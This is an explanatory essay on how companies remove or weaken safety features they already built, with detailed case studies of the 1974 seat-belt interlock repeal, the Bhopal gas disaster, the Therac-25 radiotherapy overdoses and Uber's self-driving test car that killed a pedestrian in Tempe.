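# How companies come to dismantle safety features they already built

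## What counts as dismantling a safeguard

A safeguard is a device, procedure, team, limit or published rule meant to prevent or reduce harm. Chemical plants have cooling units and gas scrubbers. Banks set limits on how much risk they carry, and social media companies employ people to look for coordinated abuse. Since 2023 the larger AI developers have also published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what protections they will apply. Companies can usually remove the safeguards they build, and they have removed ones that were working.

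Dismantling means a company's removal or weakening of a safeguard it already had in force, whether by decision or by neglect. Neglect belongs in the definition because a firm that stops paying for an alarm's upkeep ends up without an alarm, just as if it had unscrewed the thing from the wall. The forms differ a good deal in how easily an outsider could notice them:

- Removal: Boeing took out copper foil that had helped protect the wings of its 787 airliner against lightning.
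- Switching off: Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary shut down the refrigeration unit for a toxic chemical at its Bhopal plant months before the gas leak of 1984.
- A looser threshold: Meta in 2025 raised the level of confidence its automated filters need before they take down a post.
- An added exception: OpenAI in 2025 gave itself room to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.
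- Expiry: Facebook let many of its emergency measures for the 2020 US election lapse once the vote was over.
- Dispersal of the responsible team: OpenAI in 2024 broke up the group it had set up to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people.
- Substitution, or removing a safeguard on the ground that something else now does its job: the maker of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine dropped the hardware interlocks of an earlier model and relied on software.
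- Reinterpretation, or leaving the text alone while changing the test, model or reading that decides when it applies: Silicon Valley Bank kept its limit on interest-rate risk and changed the assumptions behind the measurement.
- Withdrawal of a promise about the future: Google in 2025 deleted a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Companies can string these together. Drift is a series of small cuts or exceptions, each defensible alone, that together remove a margin of safety.

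Withdrawing a promise about future conduct is the doubtful item on the list, because it leaves current protections unchanged. It still belongs there, since employees, customers and regulators plan around such promises. For example, a legislator who believes that a company will stop at a certain point has less reason to write a law requiring it to.

Dismantling a safeguard is a different kind of decision from never building one, although the two are easy to confuse after an accident and can be equally deadly. The US Supreme Court explained the difference in a 1983 case about airbags. The carmakers' trade association had argued that courts should judge a regulator's cancellation of a safety rule as leniently as a refusal to write one. The Court disagreed. It held that cancelling a rule is "substantially different than a failure to act" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw), because the regulator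 had already made an informed judgment that the rule served its purpose and was now reversing it. Companies don't have a regulator's legal duty to explain a reversal, but the reasoning still applies to them. Somebody in the firm once thought the safeguard worth having, so it is fair to ask what changed.

Failure is different again. A relief valve that sticks was in place and did not do its job. In a breach the safeguard works and the rule still stands, but somebody goes round it, as when a machine operator tapes down a guard switch. (If managers know about the tape for years and leave it there, the breach has turned into dismantling by neglect.)

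Removing a safeguard is sometimes justified. In the 1980s carmakers fitted automatic belts, many of which moved along a motorised track to wrap round the driver's shoulder. They were cumbersome and unreliable, and a driver who forgot the separate lap belt could slide out under the shoulder belt in a crash. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), it became clear that these belts could hardly match ordinary lap-and-shoulder belts, and the industry went back to ordinary belts and added airbags.

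### The seat-belt interlock

The ignition interlock, an earlier device from the same history, is a harder test of the definition. In the early 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wanted cars to have passive restraints, meaning airbags or automatic belts that protect people without any action on their part. That requirement was repeatedly delayed. As a stopgap, NHTSA ordered that cars built from 15 August 1973 have either passive restraints or belts with an ignition interlock, and most carmakers chose the interlock.

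The seat belt interlock used sensors in the front seats to keep the starter motor from running until each person in front had sat down and then pulled out or buckled the belt. It required that order because drivers had defeated the previous system, a buzzer and a light, by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them or tying a knot in it.

At least a lap belt was worn by 59% of drivers of 1974 cars, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer and 23% in 1972 cars with no reminder, according to a count by L. S. Robertson at 138 roadside sites, reported by the Transportation Research Board. But belt use in the 1974 cars then declined. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for the government in 19 cities, found that 64% of front-seat occupants of these cars wore both belts in February 1974 and 41% did by October. Even the October figure was about eight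 times the rate in 1973 cars. Some of the increase was due to the belts rather than the interlock, since the 1974 models also had a new one-piece lap-and-shoulder design.

Most drivers still disliked the interlock. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 2,226 drivers by telephone, and 59% had an unfavourable impression of it. A third (33%) said someone had disabled the interlock on their car, usually by unplugging the seat sensor, and another 13% tricked it at least some of the time. Drivers complained of inconvenience and discomfort, of having to buckle up for short trips, of feeling trapped, and of not being able to warm up the engine or move the car in the driveway. Nearly one in ten had been in a car that would not start even with the belt fastened. Much of the dislike was of the belts themselves. Only 31% called the shoulder belt comfortable, and just 7% of the drivers with the most complaints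 about comfort wore both belts, compared with 72% of those with none.

NHTSA could have predicted some of the problems with the seat-belt interlock. It had introduced the interlock without extensive trials, and the one study it had funded beforehand, on rental cars, found no significant difference in belt use between cars with buzzers and cars with interlocks. A third of the drivers in that study said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

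Congress received many angry letters about the interlock requirement. The House voted 339 to 49 to end it, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported, and few members seemed to realise that the same amendment would also set back the airbag. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet, in *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974), named Louis Wyman of New Hampshire as the ban's sponsor. President Gerald Ford signed the final law in October 1974. The White House's *Statement by the President* (1974) said the interlock's goal was laudable but called it an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". The requirement ended on 29 October, according to NHTSA, a little over fourteen months after it began.

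Carmakers dismantled the seat-belt interlock when they replaced it with a chime that lasted a few seconds. Owners had disabled it earlier, but that was breach rather than dismantling. No federal rule stopped them. NHTSA (1974) held that a dealer could not disconnect an interlock as part of a sale, and the wider ban it supported at the time would have exempted owners. Congress then removed the requirement, but carmakers were still free to fit the device. NHTSA explained in a 1975 letter that the interlock was "not prohibited" and had only ceased to be a way of complying with the standard.

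By this definition, the carmakers dismantled a safeguard, but Congress bears most of the responsibility because it had made the device useless for compliance, while every customer could see its drawbacks. But Mother Jones (1977) reported that some congressional staff believed the Ford Motor Company had written Wyman's amendment. The staff are unnamed, so this is weak evidence that Ford did.

The repeal removed an interlock that might have saved lives and left a chime that had no measurable effect on belt use. Westefeld and Phillips cite an estimate that belts could have prevented 10,000 to 15,000 of the deaths on American roads in 1972. If an interlock in every car had persuaded even one in ten unbelted people to buckle up, it would have saved roughly 1,000 to 1,500 lives a year, assuming those people crashed about as often as others who went without belts. The Transportation Research Board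 describes a test with 818 rental cars at Phoenix airport in which 13.1% of drivers with the chime wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without it. The board also found no empirical justification for the length of the chime.

In favor of dropping the interlocks, a third of them no longer worked, and the rest were making people angry at safety rules in general. But the same law also limited buzzers to eight seconds, and that part looks worst in hindsight. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, later tested several systems on drivers who had recently been ticketed for not wearing a belt. Its *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019) reports that a reminder that sounded for 100 seconds or until the driver buckled up raised belt use by about a third compared with a brief, intermittent one. That matched an interlock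 that held the car to 15 mph. IIHS estimated that the longer reminder would save 1,489 lives a year if every vehicle had it. This result doesn't apply directly to 1974, when the existing buzzer ran for at least a minute and achieved little, mainly because it was so easy to fool. Still, Congress had a middle option, because a long buzzer that used the interlock's seat sensors was within reach. It was defensible to give up the interlock, but probably not to give up the persistent buzzer as well.

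### When it pays to drop a safeguard

A simple calculation lies behind many of these decisions, whether or not anyone writes it down. A decision-maker keeps a safeguard if

c < s × Δp × L

where c is what the safeguard costs per year, Δp is the reduction it brings in the yearly chance of an accident, L is the total loss if the accident happens, and s is the share of that loss that falls on the decision-maker. The cost c includes nuisance and delay as well as money. For society as a whole s is 1, because somebody bears every part of the loss.

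Suppose a plant has a backup cooling unit that costs $2 million a year to run (the numbers are invented). The unit cuts the yearly chance of a major release from 1.5% to 0.5%, and a release would do $1 billion of damage. Society should keep the unit, because it spends $2 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. But the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage, since its insurers, its neighbours and the taxpayer will absorb the rest. Its own expected saving from the unit is therefore 0.1 × 0.01 × $1 billion, or $1 million a year. Switching the unit off leaves the company $1 million a year better off, while everyone else takes on $9 million a year in expected harm. The company would have a financial reason to keep the unit only if it bore at least a fifth of the damage, or if removing the unit hurt it enough in some other way, such as by breaking a public promise.

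People who want to drop a safeguard usually base their case on one of these terms, and they may be right. A finance director says c is too high. An engineer with a replacement to offer says the old system's Δp will be close to zero once the new one is running.

Δp is hard to observe. With the cooling unit running, the invented plant has about a 95% chance of going ten years without a release, and without the unit the chance is still about 86%. A decade without a release is therefore almost no evidence of how much good the unit does. If the plant's manager takes it as a sign that Δp is really 0.001, she can calculate in good faith that the unit should be scrapped, even when her company would bear the whole loss.

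The effect of the seat belt interlock on belt use was easy to measure, because researchers could stand at a junction and count how many drivers were wearing belts. Even so, no driver could tell whether the interlock had saved his life, though many remembered a morning when it kept their car from starting.

### Four questions for every case

The calculation depends on who makes it and what information they have, so any case of dismantling raises four questions. The first is who decided, because that determines s, which may be smaller for a manager with a yearly bonus than for the firm. The second is what they knew at the time about how well the safeguard worked. The third is who objected, and to what. In 1974 the insurer Allstate paid for full-page newspaper advertisements against the House vote, but its complaint was about airbags. The fourth is what it would take to restore the safeguard.

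The last question concerns putting a device back, which for belt warnings has taken half a century. It is easy to neglect because the task sounds like a matter of engineering. Three decades after the repeal, the Transportation Research Board found both NHTSA and the carmakers still wary of anything the public might find intrusive. Congress lifted the restrictions in 2012, and General Motors then offered an interlock as an option on some 2015 fleet vehicles, according to Automotive Fleet. Most carmakers had meanwhile adopted long warnings voluntarily, but the legal minimum for the sound stayed at four seconds until NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) replaced it. Under the new rule, the warning must keep sounding while the car is moving faster than about 6 mph and someone in an outer front seat is unbelted.

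Carmakers had until September 2026 to comply for the front seats. In April, after they asked for more time to redesign and test their systems, NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline to September 2028. The agency concluded that the delay would benefit society on balance, but acknowledged that it could not quantify the benefits or the costs.

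## Safeguards cut to save money, one at a time

Congress ended the seat-belt interlock with a single law, but the protections at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, lapsed one at a time over up to three years. Most were out of action on the night of 2 December 1984, when a storage tank vented most of its 41 tonnes of a toxic chemical over the city. The criminal charges in India covered at least 3,828 deaths. CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010), written by a campaigner for the victims, puts the eventual toll above 20,000.

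The chemical was methyl isocyanate (MIC), used to make the pesticide Sevin. It boils at 39°C and reacts with water, giving off heat that speeds up the reaction. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, whose American parent, Union Carbide Corporation, held 50.9% of the shares.

Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985) summarises the parent company's own investigation. It traces the release to between 450 and 900 kg of water that got into Tank 610, and it blames the scale of the disaster on the "incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures". That is a description of drift. The bulletin's timetable and the testimony in Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal's *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (2010), the judgment in the criminal trial, show how each protection stood that night:

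- Refrigeration: a cooling unit was supposed to hold the MIC at about 0°C, where a reaction would develop slowly. It had been off since at least June, and the tank stood at 15 to 20°C.
- Temperature alarm: the manual set it at 11°C, so a warm tank would have kept it ringing. Staff disconnected it and never reset it to a higher temperature.
- Spare room in the tanks: the manual allowed them to be 60% full. A plant worker testified that the working limit rose to 80% in 1983–84, though no manual said so. Tank 610 was about 70% full.
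- Scrubber: this tower washed escaping gas with caustic soda. Its pump went on standby on 23 October, when the plant stopped making MIC, and a supervisor started it by hand once the pressure was already out of control.
- Flare tower: its job was to burn off waste gas. It was out of service for repairs that had begun at some point in November.
- Water spray: the hoses worked, but according to CounterPunch the water apparently fell short of the stack that the gas was coming from. Nobody had cut this protection. It was too weak from the start.
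- Staff: the MIC unit went from eight operators to six in January 1983. Only 25 employees had ever trained at the parent's American plant, and the court concluded that training was lacking.

Some of the safeguards would have helped much more than others if they had been working. The scrubber could handle about 21,000 pounds of MIC vapour an hour, and the company estimated that material left the tank at 40,000 pounds an hour. JPT's *Bhopal*, an article by a former Union Carbide employee in an oil engineers' magazine, puts the flow at four to five times the scrubber's capacity. Neither the scrubber nor the flare would have stopped most of the gas.

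Cooling would probably have mattered more, because it would have left more time to respond. In March 1985 the parent company's safety chief, Jackson Browning, described what the same contamination would do at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, which never let its MIC rise above 5°C. He said an alarm would sound within an hour and the safety valve would not open for four or five hours. His estimate may be generous, because he was defending a plant the company hoped to restart.

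### Who switched off the cooling

The bulletin dates the shutdown to June 1984. A production superintendent told the Bhopal court that the decision came in February 1984. A defence witness, T. R. Raghuraman, said Warren Woomer, the American who ran the plant until December 1982, had made it earlier. CounterPunch, citing Raghuraman's evidence and a technical note, dates Woomer's decision to January 1982, after which the unit ran only when staff transferred MIC. The early date would shift blame from the Indian managers to Woomer, who was not on trial. Whichever date is right, J. Mukund, who succeeded Woomer as works manager, left a large stock of MIC warm.

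The reason is disputed too. Keswani (2010), in *How $37.68 a day could have saved Bhopal*, attributes the shutdown to cost-cutting and puts the saving on coolant at $37.68 a day, or about $13,750 a year. He gives no source for this figure, which leaves out electricity. He also quotes a confidential document from February 1984, exchanged between executives at the parent's regional office in Hong Kong. According to the document, an improvement programme that included cutting 335 jobs had saved $1.25 million a year, and further savings "will not be easy". Keswani's figure for coolant is about 1% of what the programme had saved.

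That is a small sum to risk a tank of MIC for, so the other explanations deserve consideration. According to JPT, managers turned the refrigeration unit off as a safety measure because the seals on its circulation pump kept leaking and one had failed badly. Defence witnesses said the cooling was unnecessary, citing a 1979 report that MIC could be stored at the temperature of its surroundings. The court was unconvinced. No manual had ever adopted the report's advice, and the West Virginia plant still refrigerated its MIC, even in a cooler climate. The leaking seals were a reason to repair the pump rather than turn off the unit, but repairs cost money and the plant was losing money.

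Responsibility above the plant is harder to establish. The Indian subsidiary's managing director, based in Bombay, said he had no connection with day-to-day affairs. *In re Union Carbide Corporation Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (Keenan, 1986), the American ruling on where the victims' lawsuits should be heard, records the parent company's position that Indian staff ran the plant and had almost no contact with the United States. The judge made no finding on liability.

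Keswani answers with two telexes. In August 1984 Mukund asked an engineer at Institute whether Bhopal could make asbestos the standard material instead of Teflon in some pipe gaskets, partly to save money. He added that the plant had already made the swap where Teflon had run out, and could "see no ill effects". Institute replied in September that it had done the same without trouble, and that the specifications could be changed to match his decision. The exchange shows that the plant consulted its parent company on small matters and that the parent left this choice to the plant, but not that anyone in America approved the warm tank.

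### What people had warned of

In December 1981 a leak of phosgene, another poison used at the plant, killed a maintenance worker. A second accident in February 1982 put at least 25 people in hospital. That May three American employees of the parent company audited safety at the subsidiary's request. They reported "major" concerns, including possible leaks from equipment failure or poor maintenance. According to CounterPunch, they did not comment on the refrigeration. Woomer said in the American case that the plant alone was responsible for following up. At the criminal trial the defence produced reports that the plant had fixed the faults, but a prosecution witness said some were never fixed.

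Keswani, who edited a small Hindi weekly in the city, published an article headlined "Please Save This City" in September 1982. Two weeks later he told readers they were sitting on the mouth of a volcano. Within days a leak of MIC injured four workers, and the plant's neighbours ran from their homes. In March 1983 a local lawyer, Shahnawaz Khan, served a legal notice on the plant, and Mukund called his allegations "absolutely baseless". Keswani published another warning in a national daily in June 1984. When the union leader R. K. Yadav complained about fumes and dangerous chemicals that August, Mukund told him the same day to stop making vague complaints.

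The most specific warning came in September 1984, when a survey team told Union Carbide that a runaway reaction could start in an MIC tank at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, and that staff might not respond in time. One reason for concern was that tanks used for long storage get less attention and are sampled less often. CounterPunch says that the Institute plant made changes within a month, but that Bhopal got no such help. Staff at Bhopal last recorded an analysis of the MIC in Tank 610 on 19 October, more than six weeks before the leak.

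### The sabotage account

Union Carbide came to argue that someone had deliberately put the water in the tank. Kalelkar (1988) presented the fullest version of this argument, *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, at an engineering conference in London. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* summarizes the claim that a disgruntled employee removed a pressure gauge and ran a hose into the tank to spoil a batch. A JPT article calls this likely and says that simple pressure calculations rule out the main rival theory, that water from pipe washing elsewhere in the plant reached the tank through a shared vent line.

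A later article in Loss Prevention Bulletin noted that the Indian government's scientists nevertheless accepted the pipe-washing theory. CrimeTalk objects that Kalelkar, presented as an independent consultant, had belonged to Union Carbide's own investigating team. The company's first report had not ruled out either route. It also recorded that staff could not get Tank 610 up to pressure in the days before the disaster, which suggests that the tank was already leaking. The 1985 bulletin said the water had probably entered where the nitrogen was escaping. This makes an accident more likely but doesn't prove it.

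Whether a saboteur let the water in matters less to the question of dismantling than the effort spent on it suggests. Sabotage would explain the water, but not the warm tank or the disconnected alarm. Cooling and the alarm were there to deal with contamination however it arose, and JPT, which favours sabotage, agrees that a cold tank might have made the event far less catastrophic.

### Two theories of drift

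The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen named Bhopal among the accidents he wanted to explain in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). His model treats every way of running a plant as a point on a map with three borders. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they will put up with beyond the second, and an accident happens beyond the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to stay away from overload. People are always trying small variations, and they tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. Together these changes move the plant towards the accident border, which nobody can see clearly until they have crossed it.

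Several layers of protection make that border harder to see, because removing one has no visible effect while the others work. Suppose a plant has four independent protections, each failing one time in ten when needed (these numbers are also invented). All four fail together once in 10,000 emergencies. A manager who removes one, believing the other three work, thinks he has raised the chance of total failure to one in 1,000. If colleagues have already removed the other three, he has raised it from one in ten to a certainty.

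The model therefore predicts a series of cuts by different people, each with a local reason, and nobody tracking their combined effect. It also predicts that without this trigger, another would have come along. JPT suggests much the same, based on the accident reports: different people made the decisions at different times, and possibly no one knew that every safeguard was out of service. Cost pressure explains the staff cuts well, but workload better explains the loss of refrigeration, if the trouble really was a pump that needed constant attention.

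The manual at the Bhopal plant gave the limit of safe operation as a temperature. Maintenance cards recorded that the scrubber and the flare were out of service, and the court held that senior production staff knew about the scrubber. They could have counted the safeguards that were out of service at any time.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different theory by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Under the design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes how, each time the damage recurred, engineers formally treated it as a risk, analysed it, concluded that enough safety margin remained, and let the shuttle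 fly. They then took its safe return as evidence that they could accept the same damage next time, and later somewhat worse damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers and managers believed they were following NASA's rules. On the eve of the Challenger launch, some engineers objected to launching in the cold, but they had to argue against a standard that their own earlier analyses had helped to set.

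If Vaughan is right, newcomers learn the exception as the rule, and the people closest to it are the least alarmed. Raghuraman's evidence closely fits this description. He said that people first thought MIC had to be refrigerated at 0°C, and that he later learned from a superior that it didn't. Mukund's remark about the gaskets follows the same logic. So does the defence's plea that the plant had run for two or three years without refrigeration and nothing untoward had happened. The court was right to reject that plea, because even if the chance of disaster were 63% a year, one plant in twenty would get through three years unharmed.

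Other facts don't fit the theory of drift well. NASA's engineers wrote their exceptions down and argued about them, while at Bhopal the manual kept its old limit and one defence witness admitted that he had no written order to shut the cooling down. The scrubber and the flare had been out of service for only a few weeks, too short a time for anyone to get used to it. The 1985 bulletin gives a simpler explanation than drift for those two, which is that staff failed to recognise that full tanks were still dangerous after production had stopped.

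### Does hindsight make every cut look reckless?

A defence lawyer at the trial compared the plant to an old car, which does not become defective when someone invents a new safety device. The court replied that the plant's own manuals already called for the protections. That answers the lawyer's example, but it doesn't show how often such cuts lead to disaster. Many plants run with a flare under repair or a smaller crew than the year before, and very few have accidents that kill thousands of people. Nobody knows how many have made cuts like Bhopal's, because investigators study the plants that have accidents. The closest comparison is the Institute plant, which kept its MIC cold and had run for 18 years without such a disaster, but it is only one plant, and its scrubber also had nearly three times the capacity of Bhopal's.

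The Challenger inquiry shows why uneventful cases should be studied alongside failures. Before the launch, engineers looked only at the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission later included the undamaged flights, using figures NASA had before the launch, and found that damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

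A chemical company could do something similar by recording, across all its plants, which protections are out of service and how often small leaks and pressure alarms follow. Near misses, unlike disasters, are common enough to compare, but it is hard to get people to report them. According to JPT, workers at Bhopal covered them up.

Even at a single plant, there is some evidence before an accident of whether a cost cut is routine. A manager making a routine cut would normally change the written limit first, check which other safeguards were out of action, and reduce the hazard to match. Bhopal could have reduced its hazard cheaply by turning its MIC into Sevin. At three to four tonnes a day, it would have used up the 84 tonnes in its two main tanks in three or four weeks. But the Sevin unit stood idle for a month from 22 October, with the tanks full and the scrubber on standby. It was sensible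 to repair the corroded flare, but not with that much MIC on site, and managers could have seen that at the time.

The refrigeration decision looks no better. Nobody revised the manual, and staff disconnected the alarm instead of asking what it was for. Union Carbide later settled with the Indian government for $470 million. By the keep-or-drop calculation, $13,750 of coolant was therefore worth buying if it cut the yearly chance of disaster by at least one in 34,000. If managers had foreseen a loss only a hundredth as large, a cut of one in 340 would have justified the purchase. Electricity and a new pump seal would raise the cost, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

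The case against the staff cuts is weaker. A plant that is making less needs fewer people, and it is unclear whether two more operators would have changed the outcome. At about 11 pm the operator on the new shift read the pressure in Tank 610 as 1.7 bar, which was within the normal range but up from 1.1 bar forty minutes earlier. A larger crew might have noticed the rise, or might also have considered the reading normal.

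## Safeguards replaced by something said to be as good

In a substitution, a company replaces a safeguard with something, often newer and cheaper, that it believes is as good. At Bhopal, by contrast, nothing took over the job of the cooling unit. Substitution is one of the ways safety equipment improves, and without it cars would still have motorised shoulder belts. Companies also make the argument that a replacement is as good outside engineering. Meta used a version of it in 2025 when it replaced its American fact-checkers with notes written by users.

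Three tests help to judge whether a replacement really makes the old safeguard unnecessary:

- Coverage: does the replacement deal with the same hazards as the old safeguard?
- Independence: does the replacement still work when the system it guards goes wrong?
- Proof: did anyone show that the replacement worked before the old safeguard went?

Independence is easy to underrate. Suppose a machine's controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses, and a separate safety device misses one such error in 1,000 (the numbers are invented). Harm then occurs once in 10 million uses. Now swap the device for a check that is just as good, except that one in ten of the faults that upset the controller also disables the check. The chance of harm per use becomes

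1/10,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/100,000

which is about 100 times as high. Engineers who compared the two devices on a test bench, with a healthy controller, would see no difference between them.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling in late 1982. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong, because the equipment that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

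The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of that protection. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. They had little information about AECL's internal decisions, but they observed that companies were increasingly judging hardware backups not worth the expense, or trusting software more. AECL removed nothing from machines already in hospitals, but hospitals that bought the newer model got less protection than the older one offered.

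Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Only eleven of the machines existed. On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and checked for corrections only near the start. As a result, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

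The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the beam had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, a small example of the normalization of deviance, and pressed the key to proceed. The beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help. He had been prescribed 180 rads and, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died within three weeks. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked out that the speed of her typing had triggered the fault.

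In Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had a Therac-20 that blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, where a software bug in the newer Therac-25 had killed two people, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing were setting off the same bug, since the two models shared some code. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

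AECL's replacement did reasonably well on coverage, on paper, because the software was meant to check the turntable's position. But it failed on independence, because the same program set up the beam and checked that the set-up was safe, so one programming error could break both. A different bug showed this in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. A counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and the program then skipped the position check. An operator happened to press a button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable out of place. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications from the overdose.

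Hardware backups don't guarantee independence from software either. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson noted that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

The evidence that the software was safe was also poor. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the assumption that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no reason for the figure. A company manager told hospitals that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but said when questioned that he meant 2,700 hours of use. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3,000 trouble-free hours to show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 hours. Even if all 2,700 hours had been trouble-free, they would have ruled out only faults more frequent than about one in 900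 hours.

The outside check on the Therac-25 was weak. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let AECL sell the machine without the interlocks, under a procedure that required it only to be substantially equivalent, in safety and effectiveness, to a product already on the market.

People asked AECL to restore the hardware safeguards well before the deaths in Tyler. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a consultant to the clinic recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL had meanwhile changed the switches and the software, and claimed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", although it had not been able to reproduce the fault. When the Vancouver clinic fitted its own interlock, AECL called it redundant.

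### How AECL's repair passed the tests

The eventual repair was also a substitution, and a better one. In February 1987 the American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. The halt was a safeguard, though it kept the machine from cancer patients who needed it. It lasted until August, when hardware protections replaced it.

One new circuit, which worked independently of the software, shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the cause. Another interlock kept the beam off when the turntable was out of position. Before the halt ended, AECL had to send the FDA its test results and a draft safety analysis. One FDA reviewer noticed that a table of results seemed to show that the software fix had failed. AECL traced this to a technician who had filled in the form incorrectly, and agreed to repeat the test.

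So the repair passed on coverage and independence, and its proof was adequate. The safety analysis was unfinished when treatment resumed, and it later recommended more hardware interlocks, which AECL expected to finish installing by mid-1989. But Leveson and Turner's 1993 account lists no overdose after January 1987.

The second substitution went better mainly because AECL no longer judged it alone. The hospitals' physicists had formed a user group, reviewed all six accidents with the regulators, and given the company a ranked list of changes. AECL still refused to show them its source code, and its representative said an independent evaluation of the software "might not be possible". A hardware cut-off was partly a way round that problem, because outsiders could trust it without trusting the program.

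### Uber's test cars

Uber's self-driving division replaced two safeguards in the same test cars, and each replacement had to do more because of the other. The cars were Volvo XC90s, which came with a system that warns of a collision ahead and brakes automatically. Uber had this system switch off whenever its own computer was driving. In the autumn of 2017, Uber also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

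The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, examined both decisions after one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the reasons for switching off Volvo's system. The companies thought the two systems' radars would interfere with each other because they used the same frequencies. The car's brake unit also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. These were real engineering problems, and Volvo helped Uber design the switch-off.

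Uber replaced Volvo's braking with a weaker system. When Uber's system detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and didn't alert the operator during that second. If the hardest braking Uber permitted could no longer prevent a crash, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. Volvo's system would brake hard even if that could only make the impact less severe. Uber was relying on the operator to compensate for the weaker braking.

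Uber's switch from two operators to one therefore mattered more than it might have in another car. Previously, one person watched the road from the driver's seat while another, in the passenger seat, logged events on a laptop. Uber fitted a tablet that made logging simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test, so nobody outside the company had to agree that one person with a tablet was as good as two.

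On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. This is how the last seconds went, with the times at which Volvo's system would have acted according to a simulation by Volvo:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
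| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each change discards her earlier positions |
| 2.5 | *Volvo's warning would have sounded* |
| 1.5 | The system registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it |
| 1.4 | *Volvo's brakes would have come on* |
| 1.2 | The system registers a bicycle directly in the car's path, and the one-second delay begins |
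| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, with the car moving at 39 mph |

Volvo simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg might have been walking. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber's car was also travelling a little faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it. Herzberg would probably have had a much better chance of surviving if Uber had left the system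 on.

NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities. The replacement also lacked independence. Uber's emergency braking depended on the same perception software that had failed to recognise Herzberg, whereas Volvo's system used its own sensors and determined independently when to brake. Research that NTSB reviewed found that people monitor automation poorly, and do it worse as the automation gets more reliable, so human operators are a less independent backup than they may seem. The operator in Tempe had completed that route 73 times with the computer driving, and that night she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

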